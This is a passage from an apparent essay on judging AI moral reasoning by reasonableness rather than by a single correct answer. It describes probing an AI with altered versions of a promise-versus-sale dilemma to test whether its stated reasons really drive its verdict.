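Snoswell and colleagues think that complex moral questions usually have several reasonable answers, so they would not score an AI by whether it matches a supposedly correct one. In their view, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes. An AI could meet this standard while recommending either the uncle or the internet. If careful readers accept its reasons and can answer the main objections, that is some evidence that its verdict is defensible. This is a weaker claim than that the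 verdict is right, because the opposite verdict might pass the same test.

Researchers can give the AI the same changed cases they give to people. If it recommends the internet sale because the uncle has not relied on the promise, they can tell it that he has already turned down another laptop and ask again. If it changes its recommendation, its verdict probably did depend on that reason. If it still recommends the internet sale, it may have other reasons that are strong enough on their own, and it should be able to give them. If it can't, the people it persuaded have accepted an argument that the AI does not follow itself.
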